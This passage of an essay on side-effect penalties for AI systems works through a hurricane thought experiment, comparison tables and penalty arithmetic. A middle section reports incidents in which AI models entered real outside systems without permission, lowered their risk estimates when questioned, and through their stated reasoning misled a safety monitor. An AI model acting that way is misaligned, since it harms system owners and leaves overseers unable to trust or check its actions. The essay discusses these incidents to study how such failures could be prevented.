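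Melting one gram of ice adds about 1.2 joules per kelvin of entropy, a billion times as much as the jumble of pieces from the fallen buildings. Falling buildings also turn energy into heat, which adds far more entropy than the jumble does. But a trillion kilograms of buildings falling ten metres release only about a thousandth of the energy that a hurricane's winds turn into heat in a day over sea and land, so the city's destruction adds very little entropy compared with the storm.

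A designer could ignore molecules and count order only at the scale of walls and streets. That would protect cities, but the designer would then have to decide which structures to include. A surgeon who removes a tumour, for example, destroys a great deal of order, because tumours are highly organised. Armstrong told Hobson that people's ideas of what is "acceptably similar" don't match those of a physicist measuring entropy. Somebody who needs any liquid will accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow will accept no substitute.

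### What aliens would measure

Yudkowsky hoped for something simpler. To support that hope, he imagined aliens who devise an impact measure that people would also regard as safe. If he was right about them, the measure can't depend much on anything specific to humans.

Such aliens might measure a quantity Yudkowsky suggested, which covers roughly "all causal processes worth modeling on a macroscale". Hobson's remarks on prediction offer a reading of "worth" that doesn't depend on values. If someone shakes a box of sand, the total mass and average speed of the grains are much more useful for predicting what the sand will do next than the exact position of one grain. Alien scientists would probably track mass, energy and temperature for the same reason human scientists do, so the two groups could agree on how to describe a hurricane even if the aliens shared no human concerns.

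But a description can predict well without showing which effects matter. The aliens would describe the two equal storms correctly, but they would have no reason to object more to the one over the city unless they knew that the measure should protect the people there.

The alien argument is stronger for larger disasters. An alien engineer's measure would surely give a very high score to a machine that turned the Earth into paperclips, and a human engineer would welcome that score. But the measure might score a cure for cancer just as high, because the cure would change billions of lives. Yudkowsky claimed only that people would consider the measure safe, whereas Shah's argument also requires it to be useful, so both could be right. Yudkowsky wanted such a measure partly for systems that hardly need to affect anything, such as one that answers questions from inside a sealed box or one that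 has to shut itself down without side effects. A measure that forbids too much would be a much smaller problem for those systems.

Even the claim about safety is less certain at the scale of a city. If the aliens lived underground on a planet where storms far larger than hurricanes passed overhead every week, they might sensibly set their threshold for a large impact above anything a hurricane can do.

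A measure of side effects can require more or less information about what people want. Nearly any creature needs energy, materials and surroundings that stay within certain limits. People in general also need particular things, such as breathable air and houses that stay up. A single person may want one particular bucket of old bathwater. The table shows which effects a measure would count if it included each of these in turn, assuming it compares expectations as the formula above does.

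| Effect | What nearly any creature needs | Common human interests as well | One person's wishes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine turns the Earth into paperclips | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An agent steers a hurricane into a city | May not count | Counts | Counts |
| A robot spills the late husband's bathwater | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| A wingbeat reshuffles next year's weather | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

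Filan's question, whether anyone can measure side effects in a way that is "independent of what humans want", therefore has a less discouraging answer than a plain no. His own pair requires only the middle column. The residents of a city may disagree about religion and taxes, but hardly any of them want a hurricane. Armstrong similarly argued, in his exchange with Krakovna, that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Krakovna also thought a measure need not be neutral as long as it requires less information than learning human values in general.

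### Whether a penalty is still needed

Krakovna herself raised the objection on AXRP that if a system has to learn what people care about, it could pursue that directly, and the impact penalty would be unnecessary. She wasn't very certain of the answer, but she suggested that keeping the penalty could make it easier for people to understand what the system was trying to do. If the penalty is a separate part of the system's score, a designer can examine it on its own. If it gave no weight to whether a city was destroyed, an engineer might notice before the system was deployed.

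How much this separation helps depends on how the penalty is represented. An engineer can check a list of a hundred features and their weights in an afternoon. If the penalty is a neural network with a billion parameters, keeping it separate from the rest of the score doesn't make it easier to read, though it lets the engineer test it by itself.

A better reason to keep the penalty may be that it can work with very rough information. The system described earlier can cool a data centre normally, for 10 points, or by sending hurricanes into industrial countries, for 11. Suppose normal cooling has an impact of 1, the hurricanes have a true impact of 1,000, and the system loses one point per unit of impact. Normal cooling then scores 9. If the system estimates the hurricanes' impact as H, sending them scores 11 − H, so the system makes the right choice whenever H is greater than 2, which means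 its estimate can be almost 500 times too low.

A system that tries to do whatever is best for the city has much less room for error. If it has to choose between building a park and flats on the same land, a 10 per cent error in estimating how much residents value either one could change its decision. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* makes the related point that guaranteeing an agent learns the right goal may be harder than preserving the ability to pursue it.

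The penalty can still work if a weight is far too small, but not if it is zero. If nobody thought to include the city, and the system had no way of learning about it, H would be no higher than for a storm at sea.

### Where the values could come from

Krakovna suggested in her reply to Armstrong that a system might infer people's preferences from the state in which it finds the world, an approach that Shah and colleagues had worked out in 2019. Suppose a robot enters a busy room and sees an intact vase in the middle of the floor. If the people who use the room didn't mind breaking the vase, somebody would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can conclude that they have been avoiding it on purpose and that it should too. A city offers far more evidence of this kind, since its residents repair their roofs after every storm.

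The method reveals only what people have had to look after. Nobody has had to keep the Earth in its orbit, so the orbit shows no signs of effort. The robot can learn almost nothing from a bucket that someone put down this morning, but it could learn a lot from the same bucket in a locked cabinet. A neighbourhood's layout also reflects the wishes of those who could afford to shape it. A system that learned from an airport beside a poor district might infer that people there don't mind the noise.

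The robot would do better to ask about the bucket, because the owner can explain in one sentence what chemical analysis can't reveal. But the robot has to suspect that the bucket matters before it knows to ask, and it can't ask about every object it passes. A sensible rule would be to ask when a mistake might be serious, but that already requires a rough idea of what people care about.

The robot must also ask the right person. With a bucket this is usually the owner, but an operator who wants a storm moved can't speak for the people who live where it will land. *Epistemic Side Effects* proposes that an agent consider how its actions will affect the future well-being and agency of others around it. These include people who have given it no instructions, so the residents would count even if no one consulted them.

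Developers of the most widely used AI systems have also written down what they want those systems to care about. OpenAI's Chain of Command is a framework for deciding between conflicting instructions from OpenAI itself, developers who build products with its models, and users. It also covers instructions that leave details open. When a user asks a model to tidy a folder, for example, the model has to judge whether the user would mind losing the old drafts.

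OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also contained commitments about people outside that chain. OpenAI wrote that humanity should be in control of how AI is used, and that it would not allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists as follows: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also changed the guidance on "controlling and communicating side effects". Communicating them matters in cases like the bucket, because an owner who hears about the spill beforehand can object.

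Faithfulness to intent and harm minimization usually lead to the same action, but they conflict if an operator asks for the hurricane. The storm is then the task, so rules about side effects in the task sense don't apply to it. A model faithful only to the operator's intent would send the storm, so the residents' safety depends on the model also valuing harm minimization.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more openly on the model's own values. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable failures to a model having harmful values, knowing too little about itself or its situation, or lacking the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to behave well. Good values would not be enough by themselves, since the robot at the pool could care deeply about the widow and still kick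 the bucket of water because nobody had told it whose bath the water came from.

Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products on it, and users, so it is in a similar position to OpenAI's models. The people most affected by a side effect often belong to none of these groups. A user can approve what happens to their own bucket, but a city's residents have not approved anything, and the model has to weigh their interests without having heard from them.

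## Changing one feature of the cases at a time

Several theories of side effects fit both of Filan's verdicts, but we can tell these theories apart by changing the hurricane case a little at a time. Krakovna told Filan on AXRP that such cases would be useful even if nobody built an impact measure, because the same trade-offs will arise, less visibly, in any system that learns its goals from people.

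Suppose an agent has to keep a data centre cool, a task that never requires a hurricane. In the first altered case, the agent has impossibly good knowledge of the atmosphere and a thousand caged butterflies. It works out which butterfly's flight will bring a hurricane to the city next year, and releases it. This case differs from Filan's hurricane only in that the agent causes the hurricane indirectly. In the case of the careless storm, the agent pumps its waste heat into the sea, which warms the water and strengthens a hurricane that wrecks the city. Any competent forecaster would have warned of this, but the agent never looked into it, so it neither aimed at the damage nor foresaw it.

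The other three storms are deliberate. The first crosses sea with no ships or islands and harms nobody. The second was heading for a city of five million, but the agent diverted it, and it hits a town of 50,000 because no other route was open. The operator ordered the third as a strike on the city, so the storm is the agent's task.

The table shows whether each storm counts against the agent. "Size" is the total distance everything moves. "Foresight" is the change in the probabilities of listed events, including storms at sea. "Purpose" can refer to either the agent's aim or what its task required. "Lost options" covers states such as "the city is standing". The last column weights expected changes by how much people care about them.

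| Case | Size | Foresight | Purpose | Lost options | What people care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen wingbeat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Careless storm | Yes | Depends whose | By aim no, by task yes | Depends whose foresight | Depends whose foresight |
| Storm over empty sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Storm diverted to a town | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Depends whether the rescue offsets the harm |
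| Ordered strike | Yes | Yes | By aim yes, by task no | Yes | Yes |

The size column doesn't help, because a wingbeat that nobody chose would also get a "yes" there. The other four positions agree about the chosen wingbeat, so a year's delay between the act and the storm does not excuse anyone.

That case rules out more than measures that sum distances. Imagine a wild butterfly that makes the same flap in the same air, after which the same hurricane wrecks the same city. Filan's first verdict presumably still holds, because every wingbeat sends some storm somewhere. But the two flaps have identical consequences, so no measure based only on the flap and what follows can match both verdicts, however it draws the regions or counts the damage. The score has to depend on what somebody knew or wanted.

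Krakovna was inclined to think that agents should not cause butterfly effects even when the results are good, but she added that nobody had a good definition of a butterfly effect. The case of the deliberately chosen wingbeat shows the difficulty, because the wingbeat works like a butterfly effect but someone planned the result, as they would if they steered a storm.

### Whose knowledge counts

If the agent in the careless case uses its own forecast, it puts the city's risk at 2 per cent with or without the warm water, so the penalty is zero. A forecaster who understood hurricanes would have predicted a higher risk with the warm water. The measures of lost options and of what people care about also depend on expectations, so they can fail in the same way.

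Ignorance excuses the wild butterfly, but it would be odd if it also excused an agent that could have looked up the answer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines four similar cases, in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the internet accessible.

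In the most serious incident, the model kept describing the systems it reached as simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions, and it never systematically tested whether the systems were real. Anthropic calls the model's assessment "not only biased but also negligent".

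The comparison is a little unfair because the model had been told it was in a simulation, which is a reason to believe it, and the fresh copies hadn't seen those instructions. It is harder to excuse what the model did when Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model more often said that they might be real, but it carried on much as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably made it drop its original plan.

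In another incident, a different model recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the exercise covered that company. It questioned this assumption in 1.5 per cent of replays. When researchers pressed it on who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had none. An agent can therefore be careless about whose consent it has as well as about the facts.

A penalty based on the agent's own beliefs might have done little to prevent such incidents. Suppose completing the exercise earns 10 points and entering a real system carries a penalty of 100. The agent stays out only if it thinks the chance that the system is real is above 10 per cent. In one of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, the model from the most serious incident put that chance at 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway. Naiff and Goel worried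 that an agent might change its beliefs to reduce its penalty, but this model lowered its estimate with no such penalty to avoid.

It is also hard to find out what an agent believes. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. The model's reasoning also misled a monitoring program, which flagged about 1 per cent of the actions in the most serious incident when it could read that reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not. But hiding the reasoning wouldn't always help, because in another incident the program would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't mentioned it.

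A designer could instead use the knowledge of someone better informed. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals has the AI estimate what a reasoner without the AI's limits would conclude. Suppose a hurricane has an even chance of hitting the city, and an agent is about to seed it without knowing which way it will turn. The agent is sure that a better forecaster would see the risk either rise to 90 per cent or fall to 10 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely.

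Change in the agent's own estimate: | 0.5 − 0.5 | = 0

Change it expects a better forecaster to see: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4

The second calculation penalizes an agent that acts without finding out what its action would cause. But if the imagined reasoner knows everything, the calculation penalizes too much, because it would include every wingbeat. Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that a reasoner with all the data might always detect that the AI had been switched on.

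A more sensible standard is the best forecast anyone could have made at the time. Nobody can forecast what a wingbeat will do to next year's hurricanes, so the wild butterfly scores zero, while the warm water scores high. This standard matches Filan's verdicts and also counts the careless storm.

To test whether a separate forecaster is worth the trouble, engineers could put agents in environments with mixed signals and calculate the penalty either from each agent's own estimates or from those of a forecaster that sees the evidence but not the agent's reasoning. If the forecaster prevented much more damage without stopping ordinary work, designers should base the penalty on the best available knowledge. The agent's own estimates would be enough if the forecaster made no difference. It would also help to know what the Claude models really believed, and METR, an independent organisation that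 evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

### The aim or the task

If the test is whether the agent aimed at the consequence, the ordered strike counts as a side effect and the careless storm doesn't. Testing whether the consequence fell outside the task reverses both answers. Much of this disagreement is only about the two meanings of "side effect", but a designer who has to pick one will leave either the careless storm or the ordered strike without a penalty.

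It is hard to build a useful system without exempting its task from the impact penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's answer, such as where to seed a storm, and penalizing any other influence the AI has on the world. They point out that this doesn't make the answer safe. An operator who wanted to wreck a city would still get accurate instructions, even if the AI had hardly any other impact.

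Without an exemption, the agent weighs the order against the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on the task score but not on the penalty, so that no task can justify an unlimited impact. If the limit is 10 points and the agent loses 0.01 points per unit of impact, nothing with an impact above 1,000 is worth doing. This would stop the agent from causing the hurricane, but also from curing cancer. An agent that loses points for carrying out drastic orders would also have a reason to talk its operator into giving milder ones.

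The task reading still has some use when the task is to strike the city. If the storm also floods a neighbouring town that a slightly different track would have spared, that flood is a side effect, but the city's ruin is not.

Krakovna described the task score as setting what the agent should do and the impact measure as setting what it should not do. That works if somebody has checked the order. If the impact measure is also meant to catch bad orders, it needs a rule that allows an ordered cure and blocks an ordered hurricane without comparing the good with the harm. It is hard to see what such a rule could be based on, since both are deliberate and foreseen and change a great many lives. Finding one would settle the matter in favour of a single measure. Until somebody does, it seems better to define side effects by the task and judge the orders separately.

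### Where the values go in

The storm over empty sea counts if we measure size, foresight or purpose, but not if we measure lost options or what people care about. A designer who measures foresight can easily change that answer by leaving that stretch of sea off the list of variables, or by keeping it there with a weight of zero. The designer could also change the baseline, and compare the storm with an ordinary hurricane season instead of with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Hurricanes cross open sea in most seasons, so one more would hardly count, but a direct hit on a particular city is rare and would still count.

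All three changes make the storm acceptable, but the weights seem easiest to repair if the designer turns out to be wrong about the sea. Suppose a fishing fleet has moved in. If the sea is not on the list, an engineer who inspects the agent's calculation will find no trace of it. If the sea is listed with a weight of zero, the engineer will see that zero next to a large change in the chance of a storm, and can correct the weight. If the baseline is an ordinary season, the storm will still look normal, because natural storms have always crossed that water.

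Krakovna nevertheless expected values to enter mainly through the variables. She hoped that a household robot trained on many tasks that people set would form its own internal representations of the objects those people care about. A designer could then define the impact measure over those representations and might not need separate weights. Nobody would have to write out an enormous list of variables, but a robot that has only worked indoors is unlikely to have a representation of fishing boats. Krakovna had not tried the idea and wasn't sure it would be enough.

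Researchers could compare the approaches by building three measures that differ only in whether the same preferences are built into the variables, the weights or the baseline. They would then test each measure on things people value that its designers had not known about, and record how much damage went unnoticed and how easily an engineer could fix the fault.

A measure that needed no such information would be more surprising. Its designer would have to choose the variables and the baseline, and weight the variables equally, before seeing any test cases. If the measure then gave the right answers on cases that other people invented, that would be strong evidence against Shah's argument that no measure can be objective, safe and useful at once.

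### Saving a city by hitting a town

People worried about diverted storms long before anyone could simulate one. In *In Deflecting Hurricanes, Where Do we Aim Them?*, a 1970 Washington Post column, the columnist imagined a hurricane that would kill 1,000 people in New Orleans and destroy a billion dollars in property. The columnist saw no moral problem if seeding merely weakened the storm. But the storm might also veer towards Houston or the Mexican city of Tampico, and nobody might ever know whether the seeding was responsible. Once people can intervene, they have to decide who should suffer most. The columnist thought that society might have to share all the losses, which is easier with property than with lives, and that holding back was "as morally loaded as to proceed".

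A do-nothing baseline implies the opposite view, because doing nothing scores zero however many people die. Suppose the storm is certain to kill 1,000 people in the city if nobody diverts it, and diverting it to the town will kill 50. The table also includes diverting it out to sea, which would kill nobody.

| Rule for counting deaths | Do nothing | Divert to the town | Divert out to sea |
|---|---|---|---|
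| Gains and losses both count as impact | 0 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Only losses count | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gains cancel losses | 0 | −950 | −1,000 |

Under the first rule, a rescue counts as worse the more people it saves. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised this problem in their own proposal, which would make a single AI refuse to help aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Their workaround uses two AIs, each of which calculates one of the laser's two coordinates and considers only worlds in which the other AI is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI judges its own impact to be low, and together they deflect the asteroid. The method seems to depend on people choosing the target well, since two AIs could also supply the coordinates for a harmful one.

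A penalty that counts only losses, as relative reachability does, permits sending the storm out to sea but penalizes diverting it to the town. A penalty that lets gains cancel losses permits both. But an agent that had saved 1,000 people from one storm could then wreck a town for its own convenience and still score well.

Krakovna calls it offsetting when an agent undoes an effect to bring the world back towards its baseline. This is good when the shopping agent shuts the front door behind it, and bad when an agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt. She suggested that the task score could discourage the bad kind, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is whole instead of once for the rescue. The diverted storm doesn't fit either description, because the agent didn't cause the storm but did cause the harm to the town. A designer could let a gain cancel a loss only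 when the same act causes both and no less harmful act would have worked. That rule allows the diversion without letting the agent use past gains to offset later harm.

It leaves open how sure the agent has to be that the city is in danger. Klima (2011) asks this about real attempts to weaken or move storms, and cites a 1972 analysis which concluded that seeding hurricanes would place a "great responsibility" on policy makers. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let p be the probability that the storm kills 1,000 people in the city if nobody interferes, and suppose that diverting it will certainly kill 50 in the town and save the city. If a death the agent causes counts k times as much as a death it fails to prevent, diverting the storm is better when

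1,000p > 50k, or p > k/20

| Weight k on a death caused | Lowest chance of a strike that justifies diverting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 50% |
| More than 20 | None |

Better forecasts would settle p but not k, which depends on whether the townspeople have a claim against being put in a storm's path that saving more people elsewhere does not simply outweigh. The doctrine of double effect allows the diversion if the reason is serious enough, but doesn't give a number. Showing that the townspeople have no such claim would justify setting k at 1, so that gains cancel losses in full. Under a measure that counts only losses, by contrast, no number of lives saved in the city can make up for one lost in the town.
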